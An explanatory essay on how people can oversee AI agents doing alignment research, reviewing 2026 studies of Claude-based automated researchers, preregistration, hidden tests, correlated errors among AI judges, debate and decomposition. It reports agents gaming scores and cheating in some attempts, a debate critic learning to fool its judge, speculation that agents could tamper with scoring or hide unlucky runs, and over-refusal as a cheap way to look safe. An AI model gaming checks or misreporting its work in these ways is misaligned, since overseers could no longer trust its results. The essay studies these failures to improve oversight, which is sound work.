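Someone still has to decide whether to commission the eleventh paper or the test of the theory. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the important fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. It involves judging whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. They expect people to set the main directions in the early stages of automation. Later, AI agents would propose new approaches and ways to measure progress, and people would act like a funding body evaluating what its grants have produced.

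They say little about why steering is hard to supervise, but there is some evidence that even experts struggle to judge which ideas will work out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up to the study of AI-generated ideas, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Once reviewers saw the finished projects, their scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

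In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* (2025), the computer scientist Chenhao Tan says he thinks people should keep choosing what to study. He sees science mainly as a problem of allocating limited time, money and attention. He argues that what counts as an important problem depends on human values, and that nobody can hold an AI system accountable for a bad choice. He wants AI to generate many more ideas while scientists select and evaluate them throughout a project. He has built a website where scientists can rate and discuss ideas.

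Tan is right that the choice depends on values. But however carefully people choose from a list that an AI system wrote, they can still end up with a poor idea if every idea on the list is poor. His website partly avoids this because it also takes ideas from people, which they couldn't contribute if their only role were to check the AI's ideas.

Some parts of steering are easier to supervise than others. A laboratory can count how many of its projects use sodium and compare the number with what its funder asked for. It can also list the assumptions behind its safety papers and see which ones nobody has tested. It is much harder to notice a line of research that nobody in the laboratory has thought of, and a list of accepted results doesn't show where one might be.

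## What happened when AI agents did alignment research and people checked it?

Two studies from 2026 come closest to testing checking-only oversight. In both, Claude agents called *automated alignment researchers* (AARs) proposed ways to make AI models behave as intended and ran the experiments, while people decided what would count as success. Both studies came at least partly from Anthropic's Fellows Program, so the company that makes Claude helped judge Claude's work.

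### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied a small version of this problem in which a weak AI model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on the labels. The aim is for the stronger model to end up performing much better than the weak one.

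In the main task, the models had to say which of two chatbot replies was better. The team scored each training method by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student gets if it trains on correct labels instead. For example, if the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has a PGR of 0.5.

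Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. They shared findings and code with each other and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, and they were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this made the test questions more like practice questions, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is.

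Results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on are better evidence. The team applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code. It relied on that model's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

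The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested this way. They suspect that their setup was too simple. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. If so, a high PGR on two small models is weak evidence that a method will work on the large models people want to supervise.

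### Gamed scores and alien science

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted this, and when they patched the set-up, the agents found new ways. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but don't say how common they were.

Checking scores alone would not have been enough to catch the solutions that exploited patterns in the data. On mathematics and code, some of these solutions also did well on test questions that the team had designed to differ from the training questions. Anthropic concludes that people need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

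For now, this is manageable. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. They conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Agents can try so many ideas so cheaply that they may not need a good researcher's sense of which ones will work. Designing an evaluation differs from checking a result because people do it before there are any results and have to know what they want.

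Both accounts of the study also describe the risk of an "alien science", in which agents produce ideas that people would not have considered and may eventually be unable to verify. The April results contain only a mild case, a method that keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model internally groups similar examples. Wen and colleagues call this method alien, but it can be explained in one sentence, and they say that all the agents' ideas are still understandable. They expect ideas that are harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to be easy to follow.

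In April, people also gave each agent a different starting direction. The directions were vague, such as using tools for looking inside models or changing how much weight each training example gets. Nine agents that weren't given a direction soon settled on similar ideas and finished at just under three times the human baseline, or less than 0.7. But in earlier trials, agents did worse when people gave them more detailed guidance in the form of a fixed sequence of steps.

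### Ten failures and many checks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* gave agents the broader job of fixing ten kinds of AI misbehavior, including deception, *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (harmful requests in disguise). For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

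The researchers chose the failures, the rules and the benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each benchmark before including it. A method's score depended on how far it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each of three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give.

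Every method then went through several checks:

- Before training, the agent wrote a short paper explaining the method. The system froze the paper, so the agent couldn't change its reasoning to suit the results.
- A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper.
- After training, a separate program scored the model. It rejected any model that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
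- One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents.

The researchers also tested leading methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in conversation. Software ran most of the checks, which people had designed.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for *reward hacking*, or exploiting a flawed measure of success). On the hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also beat the untrained models in nearly all the Petri conversations and still worked on the larger models. This is good evidence that the agents had changed how the models behave, rather than just learning to pass the benchmarks they could see.

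### How much depended on the choice of tests

The agents did much worse when the researchers gave them a poorer measure. One team had a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks that the agents hadn't worked on, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%.

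Chen and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. They gave three teams of eight agents different benchmarks, and every team raised its score on its own benchmark. But each team's best method made almost no difference, on average, on tests the team hadn't seen. Anyone who checked each method only on its team's benchmark would have accepted it.

In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a larger model to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The highest-scoring method got 48 points, against 22 for the best one that passed every check, and it was safer on nine of the ten measures. The system rejected it because the model it produced refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected, 69 failed this check for over-refusal. The researchers had added the check in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. If they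 hadn't thought to add it, they would have picked the higher-scoring but much less helpful model.

Some harm got past the checks. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, and five lowered the instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points. They passed because the test was too small to flag a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the test rules out a collapse but doesn't show that a model's abilities are unchanged. Anthropic adds that the models may have lost other abilities that nobody measured.

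A higher score didn't always mean a safer model either. On deception, the winning method did no better in the Petri conversations than a method from the middle of the ranking. A method from the bottom did worse than no training, even though its score was positive. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods this way for each of two failures, so they don't know whether the benefit really levels off.

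### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and a team of agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, and picking the top score favours lucky results. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

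The comparison in Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. It says that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best method from each run, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Claude's best method closed 82% of the gap in the main run, so the best human proposal must have closed about 68%, without its author running any experiments.

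Those two ideas for addressing deception were also similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

The agents have a clearer advantage on cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

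### Do the agents need human ideas?

The team also used the human ideas as starting points. In 30 runs, the agents had to begin with one person's idea but could drop it later if something else clearly worked better. They did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. For jailbreaks, giving each of five agents a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the scores were no better.

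This seems to conflict with the April result, where different starting directions helped a lot. One possible explanation is that the August agents already had better guidance. Before each run, other agents had surveyed the published research on the failure, nearly all of it presumably by people. Chen and colleagues point out that their experiment therefore tests only whether it matters who picks the first direction, not whether human ideas help. When they removed the survey from an agent team that had no internet access, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%. They ran each version once, so this result is only suggestive.

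The published research may also explain why the agents' methods were so alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one well-known paper. For power seeking, 95% used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Across the ten failures, the agents kept improving their scores while the variety of their ideas declined slightly, so repeating a method that works isn't necessarily a mistake. But the agents may have missed better methods. In two extra runs, the system accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For power seeking, the best surprising method scored about the same as the usual one but was far safer in the Petri conversations. For sycophancy, the surprising method scored higher but was less safe there.

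There was only one run for each failure, so this could be luck. Still, the power-seeking result looks like a real case of the problem with ideas A, B and C. If people hadn't changed what the agents were allowed to propose, they wouldn't have learned that the agents could find a much safer method.

### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, the researchers had Claude models read the full record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. One of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none is among the methods the study reports.

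The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. If the monitor catches half of all cases, the true rate is nearly 5%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of them, because Claude Opus 4.8's misbehavior still tends to show in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models. The same model that did the research also made the final check on each suspicious record, so it could have the same blind spots in both roles.

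### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Most of the August experiments used a strong model to fix much weaker ones. If AI systems are to align their successors, weaker models will have to fix stronger ones. The team therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

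Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, the best of which closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score using about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

The two figures are less comparable than they look, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve its results in Petri conversations about the same ten failures, and Petri also supplied the final scores. In the main experiments, Petri was an independent test. Anthropic's training also has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues say that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall. But it shows that an agent can quickly get most of the way to a target that people have defined, even when the model it trains is slightly more capable than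 the agent.

### What the agents didn't choose

In both studies, checking worked fairly well where people had set both the goal and the measure. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem for April that was unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. In August, Chen and colleagues also argued that their task was comparatively safe to automate, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They contrast this with the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues warn about, where flawed human judgement lets errors through.

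That overrates the benchmarks a little. An AI model grades the answers in some of them, and fallible humans chose them all. The experiments with single benchmarks show how badly that choice can go wrong, and Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well a method will carry over from a given benchmark.

Neither team let the agents decide which failures matter or how to measure them, so the studies provide almost no evidence about whether people could catch a misaligned agenda by checking results. A more direct test would let agents choose the failures and write the benchmarks. The human-written list of failures also had gaps, and Anthropic mentions political bias as one.

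Chen and colleagues list three ways this kind of automated research could fail. First, some model failures have no benchmark because they are new, very rare, or were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Agents then have no score to improve. The researchers suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI models will have, using the record of earlier generations. They also propose software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

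Research on harder failures may also be slow. In August, five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each method needed only half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each test took two days, the same five agents could have tried only five methods in that time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Models that predict which experiments will succeed could help agents use their time better.

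The last is that the agents may game the research. Chen and colleagues say that the agents in their study weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Agents more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or report only their luckiest runs, and the monitor looks for cheating only after a run has finished. The researchers suggest having agents develop better monitoring, and training them so that their reasoning reveals more of what they are doing. But people would then be relying on agents to improve the checks on agents, and would need another way to tell whether those checks had improved.

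## What must be added to checking, and what does each addition cover?

People can add a lot to checking-only oversight, but each addition deals with only some of its weaknesses. For example, if the battery laboratory logged every simulation its AI system ran, the chemists would know how many recipes the system discarded before proposing fifty, but they still wouldn't have a sodium battery.

### Registered plans and hidden tests

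Human scientists limit selective reporting through *preregistration*, in which they write down a hypothesis, the planned analysis and the criteria for success before seeing any results. In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, so researchers gain little by trying analyses until one gives the result they want.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis 96% of the time, and the registered reports 44%. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin had found a similar drop in large heart-disease trials. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Neither comparison was an experiment.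 Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, which may have made failures more likely but probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

An AI agent can write a preregistration plan in seconds, but it can also run the experiment first and register the plan afterwards. An agent might run a simulation a hundred times in an hour, which is far easier to hide than a five-year drug trial. Preregistration therefore needs software outside the agent's control that records every run and freezes the plan, as the software in the August 2026 study froze each agent's paper.

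A reliable count also lets a checker correct for repeated tries. If the log shows twenty independent tests, the checker can divide the usual 5% threshold by twenty and accept only p-values below 0.0025. The chance that at least one of twenty wrong ideas passes then falls from 64% to about 5%. But the stricter threshold rejects more true ideas unless the laboratory collects more data.

Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the check. Mo cites METR's finding that agents exploited the scoring 43 times as often when they could see the scoring function, though the tasks may have differed in other ways. Hidden tests also become less useful if agents keep getting scores on them, as happened in the April 2026 study. The best evidence therefore comes from a test that the agent takes only once, which means experts have to keep writing new ones. Hiding a test doesn't help if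 it measures the wrong thing.

### Recording the work and sampling it

To deal with opacity, Mo wants research software to record prompts, outputs and decisions automatically during the work. It would also store the purpose of each step and the links between data, analyses and conclusions. If a dataset later turned out to be faulty, the software could flag every conclusion that relied on it. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a similar map for a whole research programme, showing which claims nobody has checked yet and which later claims depend on them.

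Nobody could read all these records, so Mo suggests three levels of review. Software would check everything for consistency and basic statistical mistakes. People would inspect a random sample and anything the software flagged, but would fully review only high-stakes claims. Agents with a good track record in a field would get lighter oversight.

Sampling is good for detecting a problem but bad for finding every error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 results are faulty and people inspect 50 at random. They have nearly a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the faulty results, but on average they will see only one of the 20. If they find one, they have to look much harder at the other 950.

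Mo also wants a particular person to be responsible for verifying each AI contribution. This gives that person a reason to check it and the authority to reject it, but not the time or knowledge that checking requires. A scientist who signs off on a thousand results a week would mainly be taking the blame for any errors.

The best evidence for keeping records is still Luo and colleagues' finding that an auditor judged projects much more accurately with the logs and code. Mo's full scheme is untested, and she admits that laboratories would have to pay for software and storage, protect sensitive data and do more paperwork. The requirements could also push AI-assisted science towards rich institutions, create bottlenecks, and put researchers off exploratory work if they fear that others will judge it too early. She suggests subsidies, gradual adoption and exemptions for genuinely exploratory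 work.

Exempting exploratory work from logging looks risky, because exploration is when an agent tries many analyses and keeps the most favorable one. A laboratory could instead log this work but keep the log private until someone makes a claim based on it. Even a complete log leaves out ideas the AI system never considered.

### Getting better options

The easiest way to get more options is to ask the AI system what it rejected. The work on delegated choice suggests that the system could pad this list with bad ideas, so a log of the candidates it actually considered would be better. The chemists could then test a few randomly chosen recipes from those it discarded. If these did as well as the fifty proposed ones by the funder's standards, the chemists would know that the system was ranking recipes badly.

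Finding ideas that the system never considered requires another source, such as a second AI system. How much this helps depends on whether the systems overlook different things. Suppose each of five systems has an 80% chance of missing a good sodium recipe. If they miss it independently, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they always miss it together, the chance is still 80%.

The evidence on research ideas suggests that a laboratory that bought a second model would mostly get more ideas of the same kind. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models from five families the titles and abstracts of a few related papers and asked for a new idea. They compared the results with 11,683 published papers that had built on the same earlier work. About 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate literatures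 or methods, compared with between 47% and 64% for the models.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the human ideas had passed peer review and their authors knew much more than a few abstracts. But *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also found that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones across five datasets, though at least some of those datasets used much older models.

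Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

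Pairwise comparisons can also understate how often a whole group fails. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, while the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those failures might reflect faulty answer keys. But if the failures are real, no vote among the models could have produced the right answer on those problems.

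Using several AI checkers therefore adds less than it appears to. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.38, this comes to about 2.2, close to what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the figure above about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of a different panel of ten at about 3.5 judges.

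Choosing models from different families helps less than people might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of tests, where verdicts were read from the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 5% of false claims, the share falls to 2.9%. In the actual data, same-family pairs both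 accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixed pairs did slightly worse.

A laboratory should measure how often its models fail together on problems like its own. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than one from the same family. Pairing a model that tended to withhold verdicts with one that gave them readily did help.

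Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test that works without an answer key. A laboratory asks two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have given the same wrong answer. The test misses cases where both models consistently give the wrong answer, and those become more common when developers train models to be consistent.

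People who write rival proposals can supply kinds of ideas that the models rarely produce. They also keep the skills that make it practical to refuse the models' proposals. However, they are slow and expensive, and starting from human ideas didn't improve the agents' scores in the August 2026 study. But those agents were pursuing goals that people had already measured. Human proposals would probably matter more where the question itself is open, so a laboratory could reserve human ideas for choosing projects.

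### Choosing the questions and auditing the portfolio

Better options for one project don't guarantee a good research agenda. People also have to choose the questions, decide how to measure progress and divide the budget. They can then compare the whole portfolio with what they asked for.

Suppose the public body that funds the battery laboratory wants 60% of the work to be on sodium, 30% on lithium and 10% on other materials. An audit shows 10% on sodium, 85% on lithium and 5% on the rest. To match the request, 55% of the work would have to move, which is half the sum of the three differences.

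Chen, Zhao and Cohan used the same measure to compare human and AI ideas. An AI model sorted each idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed. Two of the researchers had first compared the model's labels with their own judgements on 150 papers and found close agreement. Even for the most human-like model, about 35% of the ideas would have had to move to a different kind of gap to match the human distribution. A laboratory could run a similar audit cheaply, but it would first need to decide what distribution it wants, because matching the human one isn't automatically right.

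An audit can only count categories that someone has thought of. A laboratory could allow for this by reserving part of its budget for projects that no AI system proposed, even though many of them will fail.

It is also unclear how long people would keep making these decisions themselves. A laboratory director might ask an AI system to summarise the funder's wishes, then to suggest questions, and later to draft the budget and audit the results. Each request could save her time and improve the work. But if she ends up only approving drafts, her oversight is again limited to checking, and the AI system is proposing the laboratory's agenda as well as its recipes.

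Bowkis and colleagues warn that when agents invent the measures that other agents try to score well on, a flaw in a measure spreads to all the research that uses it. Celik and Al-Hashimi worry that researchers may complete the steps of a review without checking anything, or may ask the AI to justify its own proposal.

A laboratory director may approve 98% of an AI's recommendations because the advice is good, so her approval rate doesn't show whether she is still in control. A better test would be to have her write down her priorities before she sees any advice, and explain later why they changed. Someone could also occasionally give her a deliberately skewed plan, such as one that neglects sodium. If she approved it, the laboratory would know that her approval was no longer much of a check.

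### How a debate works

Some claims are too hard for people to judge even if they have the records and have chosen the question. *Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses AI systems to point out what a judge might miss. In the version that Google DeepMind researchers tested in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a round has four steps:

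1. A generator solves a mathematics problem and writes out its solution. Its reasoning trace stays hidden.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique, of 150 words at most.
3. A weaker AI judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is right. It does so eight times.
4. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

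The same model plays generator and critic, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward in each role. The judge is not given the right answer.

When the team trained a model without a critic, the judge became more approving while the share of right answers fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held up as training went on. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate with a critic closed a little under half of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. But without a word limit, the critic learned to write at great length and won nearly every round, so a critic can also learn to fool the judge.

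In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic puzzles in only three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critique helps only if the judge can use it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so debates may not need to be long or expensive.

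Debate can also help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about a technology they knew little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but this was only 7.6 points above what guessing would achieve. Hearing from a single AI advocate didn't help. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote gave a higher accuracy of 65.3%.

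Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges also respond to style. In its study of 369 people, tricks such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

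All these experiments used questions with known answers. A critic can refute a piece of code by finding an input that makes it fail, but it can't refute a choice of research question that way. Debate also starts from a proposal, so it won't produce a missing alternative unless the critic is allowed to argue for one.

### Breaking a claim into parts

*Decomposition* splits a hard question into easier ones. People or AI systems answer these separately, and someone then combines the answers. A chemist who can't judge whether a battery will stay safe for ten years might still be able to judge the evidence about its casing, its electrolyte and its charging circuit.

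Bowkis and colleagues object to relying on decomposition for safety assessments, partly because some parts still need difficult judgement, such as how much a test of a weaker system reveals about a stronger one. They grant that decomposition is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

They also object that the parts are hard to put back together. The conclusion of a mathematical proof follows if every step is right, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on one another. People could therefore judge every part correctly and still be far too confident about the whole, as with the ten reassuring papers that relied on one theory.

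Debate doesn't solve this problem if judges consider each part separately. Someone has to ask what could make several parts wrong at once, and that question is hard to judge.

### Compressing a body of research

Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers, which people would have time to check properly. Developers could score the new papers by how well a second agent, reading only those papers, predicts the conclusions of the original research. They could then train the first agent to write papers that score higher. With fewer papers to combine, people would also have fewer hidden connections to worry about.

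This differs from having an agent select the most important existing papers, because the score gives some evidence that nothing major is missing. But the score measures whether the new papers represent the old ones accurately, not whether the old ones were right. If a thousand papers relied on the same false theory, three papers that stated the theory clearly might predict their conclusions very well, though people would at least have a better chance of noticing the theory.

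A paper that scores well could also be hard to read. A writer that learns to inform another AI agent might use dense notation or hints that people can't follow, so the score should also depend on how well people understand the papers. Bowkis and colleagues present compression as an idea for future research and report no test of it.

### Automating the checkable work first

Carlsmith wants to start with alignment research that people can check by experiment. Once AI systems can do this research as well as top human experts, people would have them run a huge number of experiments on methods such as debate. The best methods would then help people evaluate the conceptual work that experiments can't settle.

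He describes several ways to test such methods. Developers could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether a method helps people find mistakes they had missed. They could also train a model only on text from before a certain date and have it forecast events that have since happened.

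People could also study how a model behaves as tasks get harder. If they can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train the model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. A good result is some evidence that training on level 2 would carry over to level 3. The evidence is weaker if level 3 needs a different kind of skill, and it could be worthless if the model behaves well only while people can grade it.

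The strategy is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to solve the hardest evaluation problems in advance. It also lets people see where their methods fail while they still know the right answers. But it depends on having enough time for the later work, and Carlsmith worries that developers may not allow enough.

A more serious objection, which Carlsmith raises himself, is that safety judgements may not allow a second try. If a mistaken evaluation ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, the developers lose time and money and start again. If it misses a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe, they may deploy the system and be unable to undo the harm. A method that is right 99% of the time would be excellent for choosing electrolytes, but over twenty independent deployment decisions it would have an 18% chance of making at least one mistake.

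Taking small steps from one system to the next could make each mistake less harmful, and people could restrict what a new system is able to do until they know more about it. They would still have to decide at some point that a system is safe enough to trust with more. Carlsmith thinks automated experiments would be useful even if that decision remained too hard, because they could produce evidence that a system is dangerous, which would give people a reason to hold back.
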